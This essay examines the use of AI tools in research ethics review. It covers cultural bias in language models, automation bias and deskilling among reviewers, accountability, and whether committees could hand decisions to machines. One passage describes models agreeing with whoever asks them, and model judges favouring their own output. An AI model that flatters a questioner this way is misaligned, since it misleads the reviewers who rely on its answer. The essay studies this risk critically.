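Suppose researchers want to interview women in a small town about contraception. They plan to use a private room and coded records, which would satisfy most checklists. But the only private room is in a clinic opposite the market, and a woman will have to explain herself at home if neighbours see her go in twice. A resident would spot the problem at once. A model could raise the general risk of participants being seen, but it would have no information about the market, or about whether having to explain the visits would only embarrass a woman or end her marriage.

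Distant or unrepresentative committees miss such things too. OHRP was concerned that the Hopkins boards lacked the racial and cultural diversity and the sensitivity to community attitudes that federal rules call for. It also found applications for research abroad that contained very little about local conditions. More information would help, but researchers can supply it only if they have spoken to people in the town.

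If the application leaves out local conditions, a model's answer depends on its training data, most of which comes from a few parts of the world. *Towards culturally-appropriate AI for health in the majority world* cites an analysis of more than 1,800 datasets, the vast majority from Europe and North America. Creators in Africa and South America accounted for less than 0.2%. *EvalMORAAL* (2025) cites evidence that GPT models lean towards the values of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Writing to a model in another language doesn't necessarily remove this bias, according to research cited in *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate* (2026).

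#### A test in ten countries

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, tested the advice that AI models give. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage, for users from ten countries. Two other AI models scored the 840 answers on a scale from 1 (family and community first) to 5 (the individual first). Jeripity Venkata then compared these scores with how people in each country had answered the World Values Survey, a large international poll.

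On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey answers. The gap was 1.85 points for Nigeria and 0.82 for India. Japan was the exception, with advice 0.43 points more group-minded than the survey answers. Jeripity Venkata suspects the models learned an outdated stereotype.

The measurements are rough because the two AI judges agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.575) and some survey questions only loosely matched the dilemmas. For example, attitudes to divorce served as the benchmark for advice on arranged marriage. None of the dilemmas was a research protocol, and the average opinion in a country isn't necessarily the right advice for someone who lives there. Even so, a consistent lean in three companies' models is a good reason to test for the same lean in ethics review.

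The test also casts doubt on two easy remedies, naming the user's country and using the local language. Naming the country made the advice more group-minded, which would help for Nigeria but could worsen a stereotype of Japan. Using the local language, with the country already named, made Claude's advice more group-minded and Gemini's more individualist. So an office that translated a protocol before giving it to a model might change the review without knowing in which direction.

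In the contraception study, a model with an individualist lean might require each woman to decide alone and in private. This could protect women whose husbands would otherwise decide for them, but endanger women whose neighbours would see a secret meeting as evidence of an affair. The researchers would have to ask women in the town which danger is greater.

There is also no neutral model to switch to. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) cites a comparison of 19 language models by Buyl and colleagues, who found that the models' ideology differed systematically by the part of the world they came from and concluded that complete neutrality may be impossible. A committee could still give the same protocol to an American and a Chinese model and look closely at where they disagree. But the models might agree only because they share a gap in their training data.

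### Medical risks are easier to count

Researchers can often estimate a medical risk from earlier cases. At a conference on early drug trials, Jan de Hoon said that 12 people had reportedly died worldwide over 50 years in phase I trials, the first tests of a drug in people (*EUFEMED London Conference 2017*). Five of the deaths were possibly due to the drug, a rate de Hoon put at about one per 500,000 participants.

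Such a figure exists because a death is unmistakable, usually comes to the investigators' attention and fits into a standard report. Laboratories in different countries can also measure a dose and its effects on the body in much the same way. But the average is a poor guide to the risks of an unusual drug, and the count depends on accurate reporting. The 1978 hexamethonium paper, for example, left out illnesses that would have made the drug look less safe.

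Social harms are rarely counted, even imperfectly. The student sleep survey asks about illegal drugs and has a box for an email address, so a data leak could harm participants. To estimate that harm, a reviewer would need to know the chance of a leak, the chance that someone with power over a student would see the answers, and what that person would then do. One university might ignore the drug use, while another might expel the student. A student on a visa could have more to lose than a classmate who gave the same answer. The harm might also come years later, when a former participant is turned down for a job and never learns that the leak was the reason.

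Neither a model nor a committee can look up how often participants are harmed because their answers reach the wrong person, since nobody has measured it. A better model could trace more of the ways this might happen. To learn how often it does, researchers would have to ask participants a year or two later whether taking part had caused them any trouble, and they would still miss people who never found out that it had.

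### Harm to groups

Ethics committees mostly consider what could happen to each participant. A study can also harm people who never take part, for instance by making a community less willing to seek medical help.

*The Hennepin Healthcare Forced Ketamine Studies, Excited Delirium, and Police Violence* describes two studies of sedatives at a Minnesota hospital system. The second began in August 2017 and compared ketamine with midazolam. The researchers enrolled patients without consent, and the drug each patient received depended on the period in which paramedics saw them, regardless of the paramedics' judgement. The researchers planned to enrol about 420 people in a year, but Hennepin Healthcare suspended the study after a public controversy in June 2018. The participants were disproportionately from racial minorities, and many had a history of mental illness or drug dependency.

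A model could have caught some of this by checking the studies rule by rule. RAPS's *FDA inspection finds Minnesota hospital violated* reports FDA findings on what appears to be the same board. The board had allowed four trials to proceed without consent although it hadn't determined that they met the criteria, and had approved research on vulnerable patients without assessing whether the studies included extra safeguards. It had also used expedited review for at least five studies that didn't qualify.

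The possible harm to the community is harder to foresee. If people learn that an ambulance crew may enrol them in an experiment without asking, they may hesitate to call one, even if the study would never have enrolled them. A safety report on 420 patients wouldn't record that hesitation. To foresee it, a reviewer would need to know whom the ambulances usually pick up and how much those people already trust the hospital and the police. The hospital could provide the numbers on ambulance patients, but it would have to talk to residents before the study began to learn about trust.

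In the pilot on videos of young girls, most of the models' reports mentioned harm to the community. But mentioning this kind of harm is much easier than knowing what a particular community fears. The Common Rule also excludes long-range effects from a board's review, so a model that followed the rule strictly would, like a board, leave out part of this problem.

### Methods with no precedent

Jesse Gelsinger had a rare metabolic disorder that causes ammonia to build up in the blood. Medication controlled it well, but Gelsinger, hoping to help others with the disorder, volunteered for a phase I trial of a new gene therapy and died within days of receiving it. *Why too much biomedical research is often undeserving of the public’s trust* describes Gelsinger as the first person publicly identified as having died in a gene therapy trial.

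Before a first death of this kind, the reviewers have no similar case to consult. A search tool will still return the closest match, and a model may confidently compare the treatment with one that works quite differently. A stronger model might reason better from animal results and basic biology. It might also recognise that the closest match isn't close, which would be more useful than a long list of familiar risks. But neither a stronger model nor a conversation with the participants could supply the missing human data.

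*Trials in adult critical care that show increased mortality* (Russell and Williams, 2016) reviews large trials in which treatments with promising early evidence significantly increased deaths among critically ill patients. A committee that approved such a trial didn't necessarily make a mistake, since the purpose of a trial is to find out what nobody yet knows.

For a new method, a reviewer should focus more on how quickly the researchers would notice harm than on predicting exactly what the harm would be. The protocol should give the starting dose, the wait between one participant and the next, and the results that would stop the trial. A model can check that these details are present, but experts in the treatment still have to judge whether, say, a two-day wait is long enough.

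### Blind spots in a board's records

A model trained on a board's past decisions, as in the *Chat-IRB* proposal, could learn from flawed reviews like those in the Hopkins records. OHRP found that the boards neither presented nor discussed most new protocols individually at a full meeting. The School of Medicine's boards had no minutes for 18 of their last 21 meetings. At the hospital board that approved the hexamethonium study, the minutes of a January 2000 meeting listed 11 members as present but recorded 12 votes in favour of 41 studies.

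A model trained on those records would have learned that the hexamethonium study was acceptable. The FDA found the same pattern in two other studies. Board members had asked in writing about doses, animal tests or the purity of a substance, and the board had no record of sending their questions to the researchers. If the training data included only letters to researchers, these questions would be missing. If it also included members' comments, it would show sensible questions followed by approval, and the model might learn that such questions don't need answers.

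A more capable model or more records of the same kind wouldn't help. New human members face a similar risk because they learn the job from colleagues, and OHRP was concerned that the Hopkins chairs and members didn't know the regulations in enough detail. Training a model on other boards' decisions as well would reduce the influence of one board's habits but preserve any that most boards share.

It took outsiders to establish how widespread the problem was. Five OHRP staff and three outside experts went through more than 60 protocols, compared them with the regulations and interviewed members. A model could do part of that work for any board by searching old files for questions the board never sent and approvals it never explained. The model would need the members' written comments as well as the final decisions, and someone outside the board would need to read its findings.

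## Would people still review the study properly?

If an AI tool overlooks a harm but a committee member notices it, the study's participants are no worse off. This depends on members reading the study as closely as they did before they had the tool. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and look less hard for what it missed, could make them less careful. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI systems that audit software, distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss problems the machine didn't flag. Omissions are the greater worry for an ethics committee, because members can check a mistaken flag, but when the tool flags nothing, they may approve the study without looking further.

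### When a tool makes a committee worse

Suppose, for illustration, that a committee receives 1,000 submissions, of which 30 have a serious flaw. Without AI, the reviewers catch 80% of the flaws, or 24. The office then adds an AI tool that reads every submission first. The reviewers confirm 95% of the real flaws it flags but catch only 50% of those it misses, because they no longer look as hard.

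| | Tool detects 90% of flaws | Tool detects 60% of flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws the tool flags | 27 | 18 |
| Of these, flaws people confirm | 25.65 | 17.1 |
| Flaws the tool misses | 3 | 12 |
| Of these, flaws people catch | 1.5 | 6 |
| Total caught with the tool | about 27 | about 23 |
| Total caught by people alone | 24 | 24 |

The weaker tool finds 18 real flaws and still leaves the committee slightly worse off than if it had no tool.

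The break-even point follows from four quantities. Let s be the tool's sensitivity, f the share of flagged flaws that people confirm, u the share of unflagged flaws they catch, and h the share they would catch with no tool. With the tool, the committee catches a share sf + (1 − s)u. Setting this equal to h and solving for s gives:

s = (h − u) / (f − u)

Here that is (0.80 − 0.50) / (0.95 − 0.50), or about 67%. A tool with a lower sensitivity does harm.

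People may trust a better tool more, so they could catch a smaller share of the flaws it misses. But even if members caught nothing that the 90% tool missed, they would still find about 26 flaws, provided they kept confirming 95% of the correct flags. It would be more serious if they confirmed fewer of those flags. If they confirmed only 80%, people using even a perfect tool would find no more flaws than people working alone.

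False alarms could cause that fall. If the tool also flags 20% of the 970 sound studies, it produces 194 needless flags. Dismissing them would take about 48 hours at 15 minutes each. Even with the better tool, only about one flag in eight would be correct. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a sepsis warning system in American hospitals with almost the same ratio, 12% of alerts. People also dismiss correct warnings. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the AI had correctly flagged 13 of the 45 cancers that the second reader missed.

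Some existing tools would fall well short of the break-even point. In the Mirror test, general models working unaided found about 15% of the rule violations. With a tool that found the same share of flaws, the committee in the example would catch only about 17 of the 30, although members would probably soon learn to distrust such a poor tool. Mirror's own model found far more of the rule violations, but nobody knows how well it detects serious harms that no rule covers.

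### Trials with doctors

No published trial appears to have compared how well ethics committee members find flaws in a study when they use an AI tool and when they don't. The best evidence on how professionals respond when a tool is wrong comes from medicine.

Sánchez reviews a study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. If the readers would also have caught 71% of the other cancers unaided, and would have confirmed 95% of those the AI flagged, the AI would have to flag 57% of all cancers for the readers to catch as many with it as without it. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many cases the AI had got wrong.

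Wrong advice had an even larger effect in an experiment with 27 radiologists, who rated mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%, and the least experienced radiologists' fell from 80% to 20%. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of the 40 test cases, far more often than a system in clinical use would be. No patient's care depended on the answers.

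The trial in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* is closer to committee work because it used written cases and a language model. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into ChatGPT's advice on three cases. Those doctors reasoned significantly less well than the others. The course did not prevent the effect, but every participant had taken it, so the trial can't show whether it helped.

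Sánchez also cites an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy about equally under either label. Committee members may therefore already defer in much the same way to the colleague who presents a study. If so, a tool would add a source of mistaken confidence, but the tendency to defer would not be new. However, a tool's errors could affect every study the office receives, not just those one person presents.

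Some evidence suggests that people would still use their own judgment. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public switched from their initial answer to incorrect AI advice in 9% of trials, and cadets at the US military academy did so in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. AI support can also improve results in practice. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 participants, AI-supported breast screening detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard reading by two radiologists, and reduced the reading workload by 44%.

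#### Checking a flag and checking a conclusion

The benefits have been less clear when doctors have to reason through a whole case. In a trial with 50 doctors, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult written cases and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez suggests that GPT-4 helped the doctors so little because checking a diagnosis takes almost as much thought as making one, whereas a radiologist can check a flag on a mammogram by looking at the marked spot. The trial didn't test this explanation.

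The same difference exists in ethics review. If a tool reports that the consent form for the sleeping-drug trial doesn't mention dependence, a member can check the form in a minute. If it reports that the trial's risks are reasonable, the member has to weigh them again to know whether the tool is right. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, notes that people defer more when an output is harder to verify, and that non-specialists agree with wrong outputs more often. Many committee members have no training in ethics, so both findings suggest that they would be more likely than the doctors in these trials to accept a tool's wrong judgement.

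Committees have some protection that a lone radiologist lacks. Members have days to read a study, and one person who notices a flaw can raise it with everyone else. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. But several readers are a useful check only if they read independently. If they all start from the same AI summary, they may all miss the same flaw.

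### The experiment at a machine learning conference

The large experiment closest to ethics review involved researchers judging one another's papers. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared two policies for reviewers at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which received 24,661 submissions. One policy banned language models, and the other let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review.

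Among papers whose authors accepted either policy, the organisers moved a random 10% to the ban. The conference accepted 27.0% of the moved papers and 26.5% of the rest. The two groups' average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on a six-point scale. The researchers also looked at 940 papers that had reviewers randomly assigned to each policy, and again found almost identical scores. Reviewers who were allowed to use a model wrote slightly longer reviews.

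These results are less reassuring than they look because many reviewers broke the rules. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted using one in a way it prohibited. In a sample of reviews from people randomly assigned to the ban, AI-detection software classed 48% as human-written, compared with 35% under the permissive policy. The experiment therefore compared heavier AI use with lighter use, rather than with none. It also didn't count missed errors, and two groups of reviewers can accept the same share of papers even if one group overlooks more flaws.

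In the survey, reviewers who admitted inappropriate or doubtful use of an LLM often blamed their workload, a lack of time, or uncertainty about what the policy allowed. One admitted having sometimes been "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment". Yet 84% of those who used a model said they had checked its output very or extremely carefully, and 76% said it had improved their reviews. Kim and colleagues caution that these are self-reports, and cite an earlier experiment that found no correlation between reviewers' confidence and the quality of their reviews.

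Time pressure led some of these reviewers to use a model. It is uncertain whether it also makes people less critical of a machine's answers. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, describes the earlier findings on this as mixed.

Like ethics committee members, ICML's reviewers were busy, read long technical documents and often disagreed about them. But they usually knew the subject well, and they decided for themselves when to open a chatbot. An ethics committee's tool might give every member a finished report, including those who would never have asked for one. ICML prohibited such reports under both policies, so the near-zero effect on its decisions may not hold for a committee that receives them.

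### Losing the skill

After a few years of using a tool, members might also get worse at reviewing without it. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. Before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% in colonoscopies they performed without AI.

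The doctors averaged 28 years of experience, so it would be surprising if they had lost that much skill in three months. Zhou points out that the patients in the two periods differed and that the study didn't report how long the doctors spent looking. The average number of adenomas per examination also fell, but not significantly. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a different study, calls that study's results a reassuring sign that doctors learn from such tools.

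New ethics reviewers may be more at risk than experienced ones. Someone who has read 200 protocols without help can recognize a thin section on risk, but a member who has always started from an AI summary may never learn to, and may not realize it. *Trusting the Tool* cites research on office work in which fluent AI assistance left people feeling that they understood a great deal when they had learned the least. Hosseini and colleagues fear that researchers may similarly understand the ethics of their own study less well if a model writes that part of the application.

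A hospital can track how many adenomas its doctors find. Committees have no comparable measure, so a gradual loss of skill could go unnoticed until the tool was unavailable or missed something serious.

### Models that approve, and models on both sides

If members defer to a model, its leanings matter. In the ophthalmology comparison described earlier, the models rejected far fewer manuscripts than the human reviewers did. Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *AI as a peer reviewer*, found no such gap at a cardiology journal. AI reviews recommended rejecting 12 of the 20 papers that the journal had rejected (60%). Human reviewers, by majority, recommended rejecting nine of the 16 rejected papers on which they weren't tied (56%).

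The instructions may explain part of the difference. Zancanaro and colleagues asked for a review to the standards of a high-impact journal, and every AI review recommended either major revisions or rejection. Language models are therefore not inherently reluctant to reject, and an office could test for this reluctance with studies that should not go ahead. Even in this comparison, both the AI and the human majority failed to recommend rejection for about two in five of the rejected papers.

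A model may also tend to agree with the person asking, because developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often like to hear that they are right. Suppose a committee member types, "The placebo seems fine if we monitor patients weekly, doesn't it?" The model may give reasons to agree, but it might also argue strongly against the placebo if the same member asked it to. The member could then bring either answer to the meeting as independent support.

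A model may also miss problems in an application it helped write. Hosseini and colleagues warn that using models from one company for both tasks could create "overly favorable feedback loops" and give risky or novel proposals too little scrutiny. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a study of a model that grades answers to patients' questions, notes that such judges may prefer their own output and may share the errors of the AI systems they evaluate.

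In the illustrative figures, participants' safety depends heavily on what researchers do with a model's warnings. Suppose researchers run their drafts through the committee's 90% tool before submitting, and it misses the same three of the 30 flaws every time. If they repair the other 27, only three flaws reach the committee. The tool flags none of them and people catch one or two, but participants are much safer overall. If the researchers instead reword the drafts until the warnings disappear, all 30 flaws reach the committee unflagged. People then catch 15, nine fewer than they would have with no tool.

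Applicants could learn to write for the AI system in this way without intending to deceive anyone, because a problem seems solved once the warning disappears. Reviewing with a different model would help only if that model missed different problems.

### What happens to the time saved

A tool's effect also depends on how a board uses the time saved. *Ethicists flirt with AI to review human research* (Zhao, 2025) reports critics' concern that commercial boards might put efficiency ahead of thoroughness. These boards compete for business, and speed is easier to advertise than care. WCG promotes faster review cycles in Applied Clinical Trials. The board that approved the fake device in the Government Accountability Office's undercover test had also advertised its speed.

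Boards such as Univo IRB reply that faster administration leaves people more time for oversight, and Advarra acknowledges that the boards' work depends on "nuanced ethical judgment". The reply is plausible, since chasing missing signatures does not itself protect participants. But a board that halves its paperwork could use the time to review each study more carefully or to take on more studies, which would bring in more money. A board could support its claim by publishing how long members spend on each study and how often they ask for substantial changes, before and after it adopts the tool.

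University boards face a similar temptation. An administrator who sees that the tool has shortened reviews may decide that the office needs fewer staff. Commercial boards may even be better able to test the effect, because they handle more studies.

### If human review is already perfunctory

The worry about rubber-stamping depends on people reviewing studies properly now, and some don't, as the Johns Hopkins records showed. Hosseini and colleagues note that institutions often rely on checklists, sometimes bought ready-made, and that the people using them may not fully understand the reasoning behind them. Peer reviewers can be careless too. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw the researchers had inserted, while GPT-4 could identify some of the flaws.

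A mediocre tool is more useful where human review is poor, so the worst committees may gain the most from one. If people alone caught only 60% of the flaws, and still caught 50% of those the tool missed, the tool would need to catch only 22% of flaws to break even, rather than 67%.

A careless committee may ignore the tool's warnings too, just as the Hopkins board did nothing about its own members' questions. Adding more people doesn't guarantee that someone will check, either. Hosseini and colleagues cite papers with AI-generated errors, including an image of a rat with absurd anatomy, that authors, editors and peer reviewers all missed. The journals later retracted the papers.

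### Letting people decide first

Hosseini and colleagues suggest using AI after people have completed their review, to look for issues they overlooked and to check whether the decision is consistent with other decisions. Members would then do their first reading without an AI report to rely on. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that people are less likely to rely on AI uncritically when they have to decide before seeing its recommendation.

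In the illustrative example, people reviewing first would catch 24 flaws and miss six. If the 60% tool is as good at finding those six as the others, and people confirm 95% of its correct flags, the total rises to about 27, or about 29 with the 90% tool. Using the 60% tool first would have reduced the total to 23.

People might be less willing to accept a flag after they have committed to a view. The cadets and members of the public in *What is Human in Judgment?* answered before they saw the AI's advice, and they often rejected the advice when it was right. But even if committee members confirmed only half of the correct flags, they would catch about 26 flaws with the 60% tool, still more than without it.

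An experiment in peer review offers some support for this order. Kim and colleagues describe a randomised study of more than 20,000 reviews at another machine learning conference, in which some reviewers received automated feedback on reviews they had already written. Of those who received it, 27% revised their reviews, and evaluators who didn't know which version was which found the revised ones more informative. But the feedback was about the quality of the review, so the study doesn't show whether reviewers would have reconsidered a paper's merits.

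A trial with committee members could borrow its design from *Bridging the experience gap*, a study of junior anaesthetists in China. The anaesthetists made a decision, consulted a language model and could then revise their decision. The researchers had deliberately made some of the model's advice wrong. The committee trial could use mock protocols with known flaws and compare members who decide before seeing the AI report with members who see the report first.

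The main drawback of deciding first is that it saves no reviewing time, and saving time is a large part of the case for these tools. Members might also read less carefully if they know a machine will check their work. With the 60% tool and the original 95% confirmation rate, their own catch rate could fall from 80% to about 53% before the committee did worse than people working alone. That is a wide margin, but the rate could fall even further if members treated the tool as the real reviewer.

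If members do see a model's advice first, warnings about its reliability may help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors worked through cases with advice from ChatGPT, and half of that advice contained serious errors. Some also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each answer, which the researchers derived from three other models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. But other models can often get a diagnosis right, whereas a traffic light on a judgement about acceptable risk might only show that several models share an opinion.

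There is little danger in running some AI checks before members review a study. A list of missing attachments gives them no opinion to defer to and spares them from reading an incomplete file. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that a person first decide that a study qualifies for expedited review, and that an AI tool then verify that the application contains everything needed to support that decision. The same order would suit judging risk, with each member writing down their concerns before opening the tool's report.

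## Is ethical judgement something a machine should be given?

Some people would object to letting a model approve research even if it found more flaws in protocols than any committee, never invented a fact, and had detailed information about the places where the studies would run. Improving the model wouldn't resolve their objection.

Most published objections mix concerns about whether a machine should make ethical judgements with concerns about errors. The World Health Organization (WHO) report *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (2026) lists six risks of using generative AI in ethics review. Two are invented facts, which newer models may reduce, and breaches of confidentiality, which a hospital can make less likely by keeping files on its own servers. Better training and more information would help with two others, a model's ignorance of local conditions and its lack of each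 committee member's specialist knowledge. Over-reliance is harder to prevent, though it does less harm when the tool is usually right. The sixth risk is that AI will replace deliberation between people. WHO holds that it should not, and names no level of accuracy at which that would change.

Hosseini and colleagues make both kinds of objection. They write that "AI tools of today" cannot make value judgements rooted in empathy, a claim that might not hold for later models, and that people should not outsource such judgements at all. *Large language models in medical ethics* (2024) calls the models "useful but not expert", based largely on evidence from GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed.

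Even the worry that a model lacks empathy is partly about how well it would review research. Porsdam Mann and colleagues suggest that training a model on a board's past decisions would ease this worry, because people used empathy in making those decisions. That is optimistic, since a decision letter rarely records what anyone felt. But participants need a reviewer who notices that a procedure will frighten or embarrass them, and a test could show whether a model does.

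### Someone has to answer for the decision

Hosseini and colleagues want people to be "in charge so that they can be held accountable". In steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. Approving a study lets researchers expose some people to risk, largely for the benefit of others.
2. Whoever allows this must be able to answer for it, by giving reasons to anyone who is harmed and accepting blame or sanctions if the reasons were bad.
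3. A machine can produce reasons, but nobody can meaningfully blame or punish it.
4. So a person must make the decision.

The best reply is that a person can be responsible for a decision without having made it. A hospital, for example, is responsible for the results of its automatic blood analysers. If the hospital's director accepted responsibility for every approval the model issued, an injured participant would have someone to blame and perhaps to sue, though the law on this is a separate matter.

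This reply works better for blood tests than for research. After Ellen Roche's death, her family could ask the Johns Hopkins board why it had accepted such thin evidence of safety. If a model had approved the study instead, a director who had never looked at it could explain why the hospital relied on the model, but not why this risk had seemed worth taking.

Committees often fail the same standard, because they explain little and keep poor records. In an interview about *Chat-IRB*, its co-author Joel Seah asks how often anyone has attributed harm to a board's action or inaction. Federal investigators did fault the Hopkins board, but if such findings are rare, committees are less accountable in practice than the argument implies. That is a reason to make them explain their decisions, but it doesn't make an approval that nobody can explain more acceptable.

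The argument therefore counts against any approval that no responsible person has examined, including one that a committee gave without proper scrutiny. It has much less force against software that applies a clear rule. US regulators have already decided that certain anonymous surveys need no further review, and an official can explain why that rule covers the student sleep survey even if a program matched the survey to the rule.

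Hosseini and colleagues also want regulations to state that an AI system can't vote or count towards a quorum, although they know of no board that has let one do either. They argue that including one would imply that it is sentient. A better reason is that members who vote share responsibility for the result.

### Speaking for the people at risk

Committees include lay and community members partly so that experts don't decide alone what risks other people may be asked to take. On this view, the decision is legitimate only if the people who might face the risk, or people like them, help make it. A model may predict what these people would say, but they haven't chosen it to speak for them.

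Hosseini and colleagues argue that AI cannot replace the local members of biosafety committees as advocates for their community. These committees oversee work with engineered genetic material, and in the United States they must include at least two local people with no other tie to the institution. The same reasoning applies at least as well to research on people. WHO suggests that committees reviewing health research on AI consider adding a patient representative and someone with lived experience from any population the research could affect differently. NIH's *Ethical use of AI tools in global health research* describes a well-known list of seven requirements for ethical clinical research, including independent review. The list later gained an eighth requirement for developing countries, partnership with local researchers, policymakers and communities.

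But one lay member provides little representation. A retired teacher on a hospital's committee has no mandate from patients who are addicted to heroin, and a model trained on interviews with thousands of such patients might predict their objections better than he or she would. Patients' groups could even choose the model themselves after seeing its record, which would give it more of a mandate than the teacher has. A method called "Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice", which uses public attitudes to shape policy on controversial technologies, could help here. Seah mentions it as one possible approach to legal liability, without endorsing it.

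But predicting people's views doesn't give them a say, just as an accurate opinion poll doesn't replace an election. A community member can object to how the committee has framed the question, ask the neighbours, or resign in protest. Patients who approved a model would have no influence over its later advice unless they could inspect that advice and withdraw their approval. A model of patients' views would be useful evidence for a committee. The teacher's lack of a mandate is a reason to recruit members from the groups that researchers study.

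Porsdam Mann and colleagues raise a related problem of trust. Many people expect humans to make ethical decisions, and might see a board's reliance on AI as a "disingenuous abrogation of duty". This objection depends on public opinion, which could change as people get used to the tools. It is a good reason for boards to disclose their use of AI and consult people about it, but not to avoid it permanently.

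### What discussion adds

WHO describes committees as using dialogue, among their members and with researchers, to improve a study. Members hear objections they hadn't thought of, and researchers have to explain themselves to people outside their field. Participants are arguably also owed the attention of people who can imagine being in their place. A machine that reached the same verdict would provide neither the dialogue nor that attention.

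Hosseini and colleagues support a similar claim with a review of how animal research committees decide. The review found that committees' judgements varied widely with their members' experience and their composition. Hosseini and colleagues infer that such judgements require human values and negotiation between people. The finding could equally support the opposite conclusion, because if the verdict depends on who sits on the committee, some of the negotiation may be adding arbitrary variation.

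A more damaging reply is that much ethics review involves no discussion. One person can decide on an exempt or expedited study, and the Johns Hopkins boards did not discuss most new protocols individually. Hey and colleagues observe that boards' feedback tends to be about compliance rather than ethics, and that researchers often experience it as bureaucracy. They think AI is unlikely to make researchers reflect less, because researchers reflect so little now.

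Discussion is most valuable in the difficult cases that go to a full committee, where it can change the study and give members reasons they can later defend. Even in these cases, a volunteer in the sleeping-drug trial might reasonably prefer a safer decision, even if the discussion behind it was worse.

### The case for delegation

No author in this debate appears to defend letting a machine approve studies with no person deciding. Hey and colleagues mention scholars who imagine partly replacing boards, but the paper they cite presents a program for drafting applications. The case is still worth stating, because it shows what the objections might cost:

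1. Ethics review exists to protect participants and to let valuable research go ahead.
2. A machine may come to do both better than committees do.
3. Insisting on human decisions would then mean more injured participants, less knowledge, or both.
4. Participants and future patients would bear that cost, and accountability or good discussion would be poor compensation for it.

Suppose 30 studies in 1,000 have a serious flaw, and that a committee would catch 24 of them and a machine would catch 29. Keeping the committee lets five more flawed studies through. Suppose also that the committee takes six weeks longer, and that one of the sound studies leads to a treatment that saves 500 lives a year. If the treatment is also delayed by six weeks, about 58 people die whom it would have saved.

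The natural compromise, in which the machine advises and a person decides, could waste much of the benefit, because people will sometimes wrongly overrule a machine whose judgement is better than theirs. In the trial of difficult diagnoses described earlier, GPT-4 alone did much better than doctors who could consult it.

Seah adds that a machine's faults may be easier to correct. A reviewer who learns of a personal bias may be unable to stop acting on it, whereas developers can test a model's outputs for bias and retrain it. This is an advantage, provided that someone outside the board decides what counts as bias.

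The weak point is the word "better" in the second step. Researchers can measure which reviewer misses fewer flaws, at least with mock protocols, but they have no similar way to measure which reviewer is right about whether a risk is worth taking, because that depends on how much harm a person would accept in exchange for a given amount of knowledge.

People could decide in advance how much weight each consideration gets and let the machine apply those weights, much as the exemption rules determine how simple surveys are handled. This works well for studies like those the rule-makers had in mind, but it would have worked badly for an early gene therapy trial, because reviewers had to work out what was at stake as part of the judgement.

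Better machines would therefore strengthen the case for letting them search for flaws and apply settled rules, but would not by themselves show that a machine should decide how much risk is acceptable. Machines' ability to apply settled rules also remains unproven. The best evidence so far is Mirror's score on rule violations, from a test that didn't include a human committee.

### Advice instead of verdicts

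Philosophers were discussing machines that give moral advice before today's chatbots existed. In *The artificial moral advisor*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2018) proposed one based on Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge whose reactions determine what is right. Like Firth's observer, their advisor would be disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, but it would also take account of the user's own principles and values. Savulescu later co-wrote *Chat-IRB*.

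The advisor would help its user reach reflective equilibrium, in which a person's principles and judgements about particular cases fit together. Suppose a committee member believes that payment should never tempt anyone to ignore a risk, but would approve $3,000 for a week in a risky drug trial. The advisor would point out the conflict, and the member could revise either the principle or the judgement. Giubilini and Savulescu argue that this would increase people's moral autonomy and preserve what is useful in intuition and emotion while removing the prejudice.

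Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, also hope AI could reduce ignorance, confusion and bias in moral judgement. They propose programming moral principles into a machine and combining these with what it learns from people's judgements. Their test case is the allocation of kidneys for transplant, which suits the method because hospitals repeatedly face the same question about patients they can compare on the same features. Studies on people differ from one another much more than these decisions do.

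An advisor built around the user's values also fits a committee poorly. People are entitled to follow their own values in their own lives, but a committee member decides what risks to allow for others. An advisor that applied each member's values might give five members five different answers, and it would leave out participants' values unless someone had collected them. Its best use might be to show members where they disagree.

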